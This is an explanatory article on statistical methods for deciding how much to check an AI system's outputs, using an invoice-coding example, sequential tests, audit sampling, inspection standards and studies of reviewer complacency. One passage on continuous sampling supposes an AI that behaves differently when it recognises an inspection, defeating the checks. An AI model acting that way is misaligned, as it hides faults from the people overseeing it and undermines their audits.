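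The Deming Institute applies the same warning to managers who adjust a process whenever one result falls outside its requirements. Managers can still investigate a single error, because rerunning the invoice and testing similar ones leaves the system unchanged. If those tests reveal a systematic defect, repairing it isn't tampering. A faulty system can also produce a stable chart. If it consistently makes about 20 errors in every 1,000 checks, the remedy is to replace or improve it rather than to look for what went wrong last month.

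Monthly counts can also miss small changes. Suppose the 2025 routing fault had hit the invoice system, and the AI had miscoded 10% of the invoices that reached the wrong server. If the fault had misrouted 0.8% of invoices, the overall error rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.18%. In nine months out of ten, the clerks would still have found fewer than four errors. If it had misrouted 16%, the rate would have been about 1.7%, and the chart would almost certainly have shown the change by the end of the month.

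### Adding up the evidence as it arrives

Instead of waiting for the end of the month, managers can update a running score after every check. This method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, dates from a 1954 paper by the British statistician E. S. Page. It uses the same likelihood ratios as Bayes' rule but takes their logarithms, so that the evidence adds up instead of multiplying. To watch for a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, the clerks use two scores:

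- an error adds ln(0.02/0.001) = 3.00
- a correct output adds ln(0.98/0.999) = −0.0192, so it lowers the score slightly.

If a correct output would take the total below zero, they set it to zero. In symbols,

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + score of the latest output).

The managers investigate when *S* reaches a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 5, for example, one error raises the total from zero to 3.0. Fifty correct outputs reduce it to 2.04, and a second error then raises it to 5.03, so the managers investigate. If 100 correct outputs had separated the two errors, the total would have reached only 4.07. As before, about 156 correct outputs cancel one error.

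The floor at zero lets correct outputs offset earlier errors but not later ones, so a long good record cannot hide a new fault. Without the floor, 3,000 correct outputs would take the total to −58. If the system then became faulty, the total would take about 1,400 further checks on average just to return to zero.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The table gives approximate averages, starting from a score of zero.

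| Threshold | Shortest route to an alarm | Checks between false alarms, at a 0.1% error rate | Checks until an alarm, at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | One error | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5 | Two errors within about 50 checks | 19,000 | 120 |
| 7 | Three errors within about 100 checks | 177,000 | 175 |

At 1,000 checks a month, the lowest threshold gives a false alarm every month, the middle one every 19 months and the highest about every 15 years. The highest threshold takes about 55 more checks than the middle one to detect a fault. Because the AI codes ten invoices for every one the clerks check, a faulty system would make about 11 more errors in that time, at a cost of roughly $22,000. If managers expect one real fault in ten years, the middle threshold avoids that loss once but causes between five and six extra false alarms, so it is the better choice if investigating a false alarm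 costs less than about $4,000.

The test works best against the change it was designed for. If the error rate rises to only 0.5%, a test with a threshold of 5 takes about 900 checks to raise the alarm, because at any rate below about 0.64% correct outputs lower the score faster than errors raise it. A firm that wants to detect smaller changes should use 0.5% instead of 2% in the formulas. An error then adds 1.61 and a correct output subtracts only 0.004, so it takes about 400 correct outputs to cancel an error. If the clerks catch only 70% of errors, an error they find still adds 3.0, but an invoice that passes should subtract only 0.0134, so it takes 224 passes to cancel one error.

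Page built on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Wald's test uses the same scores but has no floor at zero. It has two thresholds and stops at whichever the total reaches first. If α is the acceptable chance of calling a sound system faulty, and β the acceptable chance of calling a faulty one sound, the thresholds are approximately

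ln((1 − β)/α) for "faulty" and ln(β/(1 − α)) for "sound".

With both chances of a mistake at 1%, the thresholds are 4.6 and −4.6. The managers would accept the system after 240 correct outputs in a row. Each error along the way would add about 156 to the number of correct outputs required. They would reject it if, for example, two of the first 74 outputs were wrong. On average this takes fewer checks than a fixed-size test with the same chances of a mistake. The verdict doesn't account for prior beliefs, so managers who started with a 5% probability of a fault should put it at 84% or more after a rejection, rather than 99%.

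Wald's test assumes that the error rate is constant and is used to determine which of two values it has, which makes it suitable for deciding whether to accept a new version. CUSUM allows for a change at some unknown moment, so it suits a system already in use. A firm could run Wald's test on the invoice software after each announced update and CUSUM between updates.

### How much of the old record to keep

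After an update, the simplest policies are to keep the whole record or to start again from zero. Keeping it risks judging a new system by its predecessor's work, while starting again discards expensive evidence, even if the vendor only fixed a spelling mistake in a menu. The mathematical results do not themselves justify keeping the old record. Salako and Muhammad, in their 2026 paper on driving software, apply their calculations only between significant updates or changes in driving conditions. Significant updates include further training and changes to the software's alarm threshold.

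Researchers have looked for a middle way based on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao describe work from 2020 that applied conservative Bayesian inference to this belief, both for systems that replace older ones and for systems that move to a new environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an example in which a self-driving car has operated safely in a city during the winter and the assessors want to make a claim about the summer. They need three numbers from the assessors:

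1. how confident they are that the failure rate is very low in each season (80% confident that it is at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios)
2. how confident they are that summer is no more dangerous than winter (90%, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving)
3. the highest failure rate they would accept in summer (one in 1,000).

The method then looks for the least favourable prior that agrees with these beliefs. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit also levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter scenarios cannot remove the assessors' doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

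The ratio of roughly eight to one depends on those beliefs, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The ratio still indicates how steep a cautious discount can be. The next table applies different discounts to the 200 correct invoices from before the update and gives the probability of a fault if the first invoice after the update is wrong.

| Weight given to each old check | The 200 old checks count as | Probability of a fault after the error |
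|---|---|---|
| 0% (full reset) | 0 | 51% |
| 12% (about eight to one) | 24 | 40% |
| 50% | 100 | 13% |
| 100% (no discount) | 200 | 2% |

A fixed discount is easy to apply but works badly when the old record is very long. Half of 3,000 correct outputs is still 1,500, enough to make one new error look almost irrelevant. It may be better to state a probability that the update made the old record worthless. If the managers put this at 10%, and otherwise expect the system to behave as before, their probability of a fault after 200 old correct outputs is 0.6%, and the first new error raises it to 11%. With 3,000 old correct outputs, the error would still raise it to 9%. As in the driving example, a longer record does not remove doubt about whether it still applies.

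The managers can reduce that doubt by testing the new version on old invoices. If their log contains 3,000 invoices with known correct codes, they can run them through the updated software and compare the results automatically. Clerks need to check only the invoices whose codes have changed. If none have, the rule of three implies that the update changes at most 0.1% of codes on invoices like these, so it can have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. This is much stronger evidence for "no worse" than the vendor's assurance. The evidence is weaker if the vendor trained the new version on the firm's corrected invoices, because the software may just have learned those answers. The test also doesn't cover kinds of invoice that are missing from the log.

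How much of the earlier record to keep should therefore depend on what changed. When the vendor replaces the whole model, a sensible default is to set the whole record aside until a test on old invoices supports keeping some of it. The same test should follow any change to the instructions, even one that looks trivial.

Repeating the test on a fixed set of invoices every week would also help catch unannounced changes. The set has to include difficult cases. In 2025 Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults that users were reporting, partly because its model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

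## How much to verify as the record lengthens

Suppose several months pass without an update, the charts show nothing unusual, and the clerks have found hardly any errors. Some researchers argue that consistent accuracy calls for more verification, although common sense suggests that the clerks can now check less.

Part of the disagreement is over what "more" checking means, because checks have different purposes. A clerk may check an invoice to correct it before the firm pays, to learn whether the system has got worse, or to add to the evidence for a claim about its error rate. A long clean run is a good reason to check fewer invoices to correct errors, but it doesn't justify ending the checks for deterioration. Managers need more evidence only if they want to make a stronger claim or trust the system with more expensive decisions.

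### When a check pays for itself

A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. It is therefore worth its price when

error rate × catch rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check.

In the invoice example, checking breaks even at an error rate of $5/(0.7 × $2,000), or about 0.36%. A faulty system's 2% error rate is far above this, and a sound system's 0.1% is well below it. If the managers knew the system was sound, checking every invoice would cost more than it saved.

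Because the managers don't know whether the system is faulty, they should use the expected error rate, which reaches the 0.36% needed to justify full checking when the probability of a fault is about 13.5%. If the first invoice anyone checks is wrong, that probability rises to 51%, and the clerks should check everything. If the same error comes after 200 correct outputs, the probability is only 2%, and they shouldn't. Full checking would not have paid at the start either, when the managers put the probability at 5%. But this rule includes only the value of correcting errors and leaves out what the managers learn from checking. If they never checked, they could lose $400,000 a month to a faulty system without finding out.

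The 13.5% figure also depends on the assumption that the error rate is either 0.1% or 2%. Managers who doubt that assumption can ask for direct evidence that the rate is below 0.36%. By the rule of three, this takes about 840 outputs checked against the ground truth with no errors found. If the clerks do the checking and catch 70% of errors, it takes about 1,200 outputs and costs $6,000. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends this kind of test before anyone stops checking.

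Lijo also considers how long a check should take. In his model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. After *V* minutes, the probability that the draft still contains an undetected error is *q*e<sup>−*V*/κ</sup>. One more minute would find such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, and would save *D* − *R* minutes, where *D* is the time an uncaught error costs later and *R* is the time it takes to repair now. The reviewer should stop once another minute is expected to save less than a minute. That happens when the probability of a remaining error falls to

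κ/(*D* − *R*).

With κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *D* at 600, this is about 0.85%. A reviewer who follows the rule lets errors through at that rate whether the AI errs on 2% of drafts or 20%. A more accurate AI saves reviewing time, but the finished work has no fewer errors until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on how the search works, and Lijo found that the rate of uncaught errors varies when he assumes other detection curves. If the clerks' checks followed the same pattern, brief checks would be worth their cost at error rates as low as 0.21%, and for a faulty system it would be worth spending about $9.40 on a check that catches 90% of errors.

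The model also suggests that trusting a system too much is worse than trusting it too little. With the same numbers, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time spent dealing with the extra errors, provided the rate is high enough that the reviewer still checks something. A reviewer who thinks the rate is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

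If every output needs a check, the cost of checking can also determine whether the AI is worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that AI is worth using even at full review where checking costs much less than producing the output, as in extracting fields from documents, but not where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching one. Coding an ordinary invoice is probably closer to the first case, and deciding how to tax an unusual transaction closer to the second.

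### Sampling to detect deterioration

Once checking every invoice costs more than it saves, a small random sample can still show whether the system has got worse. Suppose the clerks audit 300 random invoices a month, which costs $1,500. If the error rate rises to 2% and they catch 70% of errors, each audited invoice has a 1.4% chance of revealing one. The chance that they find at least one error in the 300 invoices is 1 − 0.986<sup>300</sup>, or about 98.5%.

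But a sound system will also produce at least one such discovery in about 19% of months. The table shows how the managers should interpret the results if they put the probability of a fault at 5% before the audit.

| Errors found in 300 audits | Chance if the system is sound | Chance if it is faulty | Probability of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 17% | 6% | 1.9% |
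| 2 | 1.8% | 13% | 28% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 79% | 97% |

A single error should reassure the clerks a little, since a faulty system would usually have produced more. Two errors raise the probability that the system is faulty above 13.5%, so the clerks should start checking everything.

After subtracting the few losses it prevents directly, the audit costs about $1,800 a month, including the occasional month of needless full checking after a false alarm. If a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for five more months, finding it saves over $1 million, so the audit would pay for itself even if such a fault occurred only once in fifty years.

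The number of audits needed depends on how large a change the managers want to detect, and hardly at all on how many invoices the firm processes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether research staff still understand the work AI does for them, calculates that if a quarter of audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. If only 2% would fail, a 99% chance requires 228 audits, even if auditors miss nothing. The proposal gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing some cases at random to follow trends.

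Checking suspicious cases is the best way to find errors to correct, but a poor way to estimate the error rate. SNAP, the American food-aid programme, separates the two tasks. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-interview them and collect new information, which the government uses to estimate how much states overpay or underpay. To catch mistakes before the money goes out, states can instead target the cases most likely to be wrong. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated such targeting and found that using statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI that flags specific discrepancies. The result depends on assumptions about the AI, including that it flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file. The AI could not flag income that an applicant never mentioned. If a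 state counted only the errors its AI had flagged, it would underestimate its error rate, and only the random reviews would reveal the difference.

The sample must also never shrink to zero, however good the record. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to systems that attach a confidence score to each output. Its simplest method audits every output that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. Suppose this probability is 3% and the firm accepts that 10% of errors will escape review. An error found in a spot check then probably means that about 32 others went unchecked, so the method raises the threshold sharply. An error among the low-scoring outputs lowers the threshold by about 1/290 as much, and correct outputs leave it unchanged.

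The method does not require a stable error rate or independent errors. In the long run, the share of errors that escape review differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/*n*,

where η is the size of the adjustments, γ is the spot-check probability and *n* is the expected number of errors. If γ falls towards zero, the bound grows without limit, because nobody would ever learn about errors in outputs that the system was confident about. The bound is also weak when errors are rare. A sound invoice system makes about 120 errors a year, and with 3% spot checks the share that escapes could still be 28 percentage points or more above the target. A faulty system makes that many errors in 18 days. The guarantee therefore becomes useful soonest for the systems that need it most, though it assumes that auditors never miss an error.

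### Inspection rules from industry

Factories had to decide how much to inspect long before AI. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a plan for items that come off a production line one at a time. Inspectors check every item until they find *i* good ones in a row, then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking every item (plan described in Hryniewicz, 2011, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*).

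If each check has a probability *p* of finding a defect, the long-run share of items inspected is *f*/[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>]. The table applies this formula to the invoices, with *f* at 3%, *i* at 1,000 and the usual 70% catch rate.

| Error rate | Share of invoices checked | Monthly cost of checks | Uncaught errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | $2,900 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 51% | $25,000 | 32 |
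| 1% | 97% | $49,000 | 32 |
| 2% | Nearly 100% | $50,000 | 60 |

With these settings the plan does roughly what the break-even rule recommends, and the managers never have to estimate the error rate.

Hryniewicz considers the plan's strong reaction to a single defect its weakest point. Even with a sound system, the clerks would have to return to full checking about every five months, for about 1,450 invoices each time, at a cost of around $7,200. Dodge and his colleague Torrey later proposed a version in which inspectors return to full checking only if a second defect follows soon after the first. Another version also has them inspect the next four items after any defect, in case quality has suddenly collapsed.

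For goods that arrive in batches, the International Organization for Standardization publishes a standard called ISO 2859-1. Inspectors take a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the batch according to the number of defects. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* lists the conditions for changing how strict the inspection is:

| Current inspection | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
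| Normal | Tighten | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened | Return to normal | Five acceptances in a row |
| Normal | Reduce | A score based on recent batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Return to normal | One rejection |
| Tightened | Stop inspecting and accepting batches | Five rejections |

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a further step called skip-lot inspection. If quality has been consistently good, and the producer and product qualify, inspectors can skip some randomly chosen batches. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden expects this to save money. The switching rules reward success with less inspection, which gives suppliers a reason to maintain quality. They also protect buyers if quality slips, because one bad batch is enough to end reduced inspection.

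AI outputs break several of the assumptions behind these plans. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines a process as being in statistical control if every item is equally likely to be defective and defects are independent of each other. If the process is in control and inspectors catch every defect in the items they check, Dodge's plan with the settings above lets through at most 0.19% defective items on average, however bad the process is. Without control, the figure can reach 3.1%.

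The higher figure is for a process that makes only good items while inspectors check everything and only bad ones when they switch to sampling. On average, about 32 bad items get through before the sample catches one. Inspectors then check the next 1,000 items, all of them good, and return to sampling, so about 32 of every 1,033 items are undetected defects. Hryniewicz cites a description of this process as the work of an "evil demon" who knows the inspector's every move, and critics consider it hardly realistic. An AI that behaved differently when it recognised an inspection would come close to it. A more ordinary danger is that the vendor releases a bad update just after the clerks have started sampling.

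ISO 2859-1 likewise assumes a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and it calls for different processes to be treated separately. A new model version is in effect a new process, even if the product keeps its name. Errors caused by one supplier's new invoice layout are also not independent. An accounts department would therefore keep separate counts for routine and unusual invoices, and restart the inspection plan after a major update. Dodge's formulas assume that inspectors miss nothing, so they don't account for reviewers who miss 30% of errors, though the new ISO edition has a clause on inspection errors.

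### Larger stakes and stronger claims

A firm whose AI has done well is likely to give it more important work. Suppose the managers consider using it for large invoices, where an uncaught error costs $20,000. The break-even error rate falls to 0.036%, and even with a sound system, each $5 check prevents an expected loss of $14. Checking large invoices is therefore worthwhile even if the record justifies leaving small ones unchecked.

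To show that the error rate is below 0.036%, the clerks would need about 12,000 checks without finding an error, at a cost of $60,000. If the firm receives only 200 large invoices a month, it would do better to check them all for $1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to any stronger claim. At 300 audits a month and a 70% catch rate, the managers could support a bound of 1% after about six weeks, 0.1% after 14 months and 0.01% after almost 12 years. They don't have to audit more each month, since the evidence accumulates as long as the system stays the same. Few AI products are likely to stay the same for 12 years, so a routine audit is unlikely to support the 0.01% bound.

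Wider use also raises the cost of a fault. If the firm processes 100,000 invoices a month, a faulty system costs it $4 million a month instead of $400,000. The clerks might audit 300 invoices every week to find a fault sooner, though this would be a smaller share of the total than before. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports a broader version of this concern from the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, and that competition pushes firms to use outputs before anyone has checked them properly. Catalini compares the resulting hidden risk to a debt that will come due. This is a good argument against letting the audit fall behind as volume grows, but it doesn't show that firms should check every output of a system with a good record.

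Delays and reviewer mistakes can also be reasons to check less. If a check delays payment long enough for the firm to lose a $20 early-payment discount, the check costs $25 in total, and the break-even error rate rises to 1.8%. Reviewers may also overrule correct outputs. If clerks did this to one correct invoice in 1,000, checking every invoice from a sound system would add about ten errors a month and remove seven.

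### The reliability paradox

A separate argument for more human involvement is that people need practice to remain able to do the work. The formula mentioned earlier for the share of cases they must handle themselves comes from Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*. In their model, a firm keeps people involved in a share *h* of the work, and the AI fails with probability π. People lose skill in proportion to γ(1 − *h*) and gain it in proportion to φ*h*π, where γ and φ are again the speeds at which skill fades and builds. Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which gives

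*h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

*The Institutional Window* calls the result a reliability paradox and applies the formula to several occupations. It puts the share at 75% for software development, assuming AI fails 30% of the time, and at 92% for radiology, assuming 10%. These figures are rough calibrations, not measurements. The paper based its estimate of how fast skills fade partly on a study of colonoscopies, in which experienced doctors' unaided detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely worked with AI. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the decline.

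The paradox depends heavily on how people learn. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. Singh and colleagues also consider another form of learning, in which people learn only from working alongside a functioning AI. The required share would then be γ/(φ + γ), which doesn't depend on the failure rate. With the same values for radiology, it would be 53%.

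*The Institutional Window* argues that checking correct outputs probably teaches people little. It cites an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead people, but much weaker evidence about what people learn from checking correct ones.

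The model also assumes that people see failures only as often as the AI currently produces them. An accounts department could give its clerks old invoices the AI had miscoded, or have them code some invoices before seeing its answer. Singh and colleagues mention similar measures, including settings without AI and a minimum number of cases people must handle before they get access to it. With enough such practice, the share of live work that clerks need to do could stay the same or fall as the AI improves.

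The formula also doesn't determine how much skill is worth keeping. Singh and colleagues find that when workers in the model cannot change jobs, a firm should involve people less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it will need them less often. If workers can move, a firm may keep them involved to attract people who want to learn, and greater reliability can then raise or lower the best level of involvement. Both results are compatible with the paradox, since a skill can become both harder to preserve and less valuable.

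The invoice example shows how expensive it could be to preserve the clerks' ability to code by hand. If they coded half of the invoices at their old error rate of 1%, the firm would have 45 more errors a month than if a sound AI coded them all. The extra errors would cost $90,000 a month, more than four times the cost of all the errors the AI makes. Comparing the clerks' codes with the AI's before payment would avoid most of this loss, but the firm would still have to pay the clerks' wages. A smaller programme of practice on difficult cases therefore seems much more sensible, especially if the firm can hire outside help in an emergency.

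Catalini argues that people learn to judge work by doing the entry-level tasks that AI now takes over, and Murray reports research in which employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI had fallen by about 16%. If that continues, firms may eventually run short of people who can carry out even a small audit well. They would have to train new experts, because having the remaining ones check more outputs would not replenish the supply.

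### How workers decide what to check

Managers can choose the right amount of checking and still not get it, because workers may choose differently. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker can do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. The worker applies a break-even rule much like the firm's, but with their own costs and benefits.

Suppose a miscoded invoice costs a clerk the equivalent of $100 in blame and rework, and a check takes effort that the clerk values at $1. If checks catch 70% of errors, checking benefits the clerk only when the error rate is above 1.4%, while the firm wants checks at any rate above 0.36%. As a good record lowers everyone's estimate of the error rate, the clerk will want to stop checking long before the firm does. Even if the first invoice anyone checks is wrong, the expected error rate rises only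 to 1.07%. The firm would then gain about $10 from each further check, but the clerk would still prefer to skip it.

Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can lower some workers' success rates. In their main numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. Workers who are slow at the task and poor at spotting errors prefer to delegate everything without checking, which lowers their success rate by ten percentage points. When the AI is somewhat more accurate, more workers do the same, even if it is still less accurate than they are. The harm affects still more workers if they overestimate the AI.

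The researchers used one clinician's records from a study of chest X-rays to show how real data could fit the model. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI got 14 right by itself. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. Under the model's assumptions, these results imply that the clinician noticed only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case drop with the AI's help could easily be chance, so the example does not test the method.

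One remedy in the model is to reward verification, which leads more workers to check and reduces the harm from careless delegation. In the invoice example, a bonus of slightly more than 25 cents per check would persuade the clerk to check after that first error. The firm would need a way to tell a real check from a click on "approve".

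## Why people check less after sustained success, and how to keep checks working

Suppose the clerks audit 300 random invoices a month and find almost nothing wrong for a year. The calculations so far assume that they still catch 70% of errors. If they pay less attention, they will catch fewer, but nobody can tell this from the log because an invoice with a missed error is recorded as correct.

| Catch rate | Chance that an audit of 300 finds any error from a faulty system | Probability of a fault after a clean audit, starting from 5% |
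|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98.5% | 0.1% |
| 35% | 88% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 45% | 2.9% |

If the catch rate fell to 3.5%, clerks would record as few errors from a faulty system as alert clerks record from a sound one. Managers could then conclude that the software is good when tired clerks are missing its errors.

### Why attention fades

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise it while taking away the practice they would need to step in. It also cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of later evidence found that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't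 eliminate it.

Moving attention elsewhere can be reasonable, as when a clerk answers supplier queries instead of rereading correct invoices. But people don't always notice that they have done it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking once a tool seemed to be doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had, including one who became careful again when an AI cited a nonexistent article.

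People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Further experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when targets were rare, people could still tell images with a target from those without one just as well, but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target.

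Bayes' rule supports this up to a point. Suppose an invoice looks slightly odd, and wrong invoices look this way 20 times as often as correct ones. If the AI miscodes 10% of invoices, the probability that this one is wrong is 69%, but if the AI miscodes 0.1%, the probability is only 2%. A clerk who objects only when an error seems more likely than not would query the invoice from the weaker AI and pass the same invoice from the better one. The clerk has estimated the probability correctly but set the threshold too high, because even a 2% chance of a $2,000 error is an expected loss of $40, which easily justifies another $5 check.

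Adding reviewers may not help if they all use the same threshold for flagging an error. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells (blasts) in images of white blood cells. Students who were told that 10% of the images showed blasts missed 51% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer has a 49% chance of catching an error and they judge independently, a majority of three has only a 48.5% chance of catching it, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. An office with several reviewers should therefore look again whenever any of them objects, though this will also produce more false alarms.

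Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts. The researchers mixed in other images and showed users the correct answer after each of those. Blasts appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some groups and in 50% for others. Individual users in the 20% groups missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images, while those in the 50% groups missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The examples people learn from can therefore change how readily they report a rare problem, even if the problem is equally rare in their real work.

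People may also skip checks because checking seldom pays, however alert and well informed they are. According to a model in Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a worker who wants to earn as much as possible for the least effort accepts the AI's answer whenever

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β).

Here *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities that the AI and the worker would be right, λ is the cost of the worker's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 1 cent, the reward is 6 cents and there is no penalty, the worker will defer to an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than the worker.

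Workers can also pick up the habit of not checking from colleagues. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 workers who could do each task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When workers learned from each other's results, their opinions of the AI became more alike, but on average they didn't trust it more. Biswas also made accepting answers unchecked more attractive as more colleagues visibly did so. As Biswas increased this effect from zero to its maximum, the share of tasks on which workers verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%.

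The simulation contains no data from real people, and Biswas assumed that workers copy each other, so it is more useful for comparing remedies than for showing that copying happens. With a poor AI, hard tasks and colleagues who visibly skipped checks, simulated workers verified only 4% of answers. Making checks take much less effort raised this to 12%, and reducing the influence of colleagues' unchecked use raised it to 17%. Nearly everyone checked when they could see their colleagues checking, but only when this effect was set very strong. An accounts department could easily test this by showing the team which invoices each clerk has checked.

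### Checks that could not have found the error

Even people who check conscientiously can also have little chance of finding the error. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who knew Python, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another third. In the rest, it had a silent error, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

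In 71 recorded tasks with silent errors, participants fixed 28 of the errors and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they found one.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
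| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. To find an error like this, a reviewer has to think of a way the work could be wrong and then choose a test that would give a different result if it were.

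These results also make surveys about checking hard to interpret. Two-thirds of the frequent chatbot users in Pyae's 2026 survey said they double-checked answers before acting on them. The programmers did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks with silent errors, but they produced evidence that could have revealed the error in only 49% of those tasks. A manager who asks clerks whether they verify the AI's codes will learn little about the catch rate. Counting keystrokes wouldn't help either, because participants who fixed a silent error typed no faster than those who missed one. They did spend a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

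Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the vigilance people regain after an obvious failure may fade after a single success, though they call this evidence preliminary. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

Their caution is well founded. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure. If a failure had made them more alert and the effect had then worn off, the figure should have returned to about 39%, rather than dropping to 9%. Across all the tasks combined, participants fixed about the same share of silent errors before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

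Participants improved more clearly after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often after the feedback, and their confidence stayed as high, but they were better at recognising an error when they saw the evidence. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

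Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests choosing invoice reviewers for their knowledge of tax and accounting rather than their familiarity with the software. The experiment can't show how a long run of success affects people, because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. But it shows that people can miss most silent errors even when errors are common.

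### Whether a better AI makes people careless

An early field experiment suggested that people may make worse decisions with a better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications solely for the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested respondents' maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to one of four levels of AI advice and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

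| AI advice | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the advice | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, and made slightly better decisions. Dell'Acqua concludes that a very good AI makes people more likely to stop paying attention, so a firm may sometimes get better results from a worse one.

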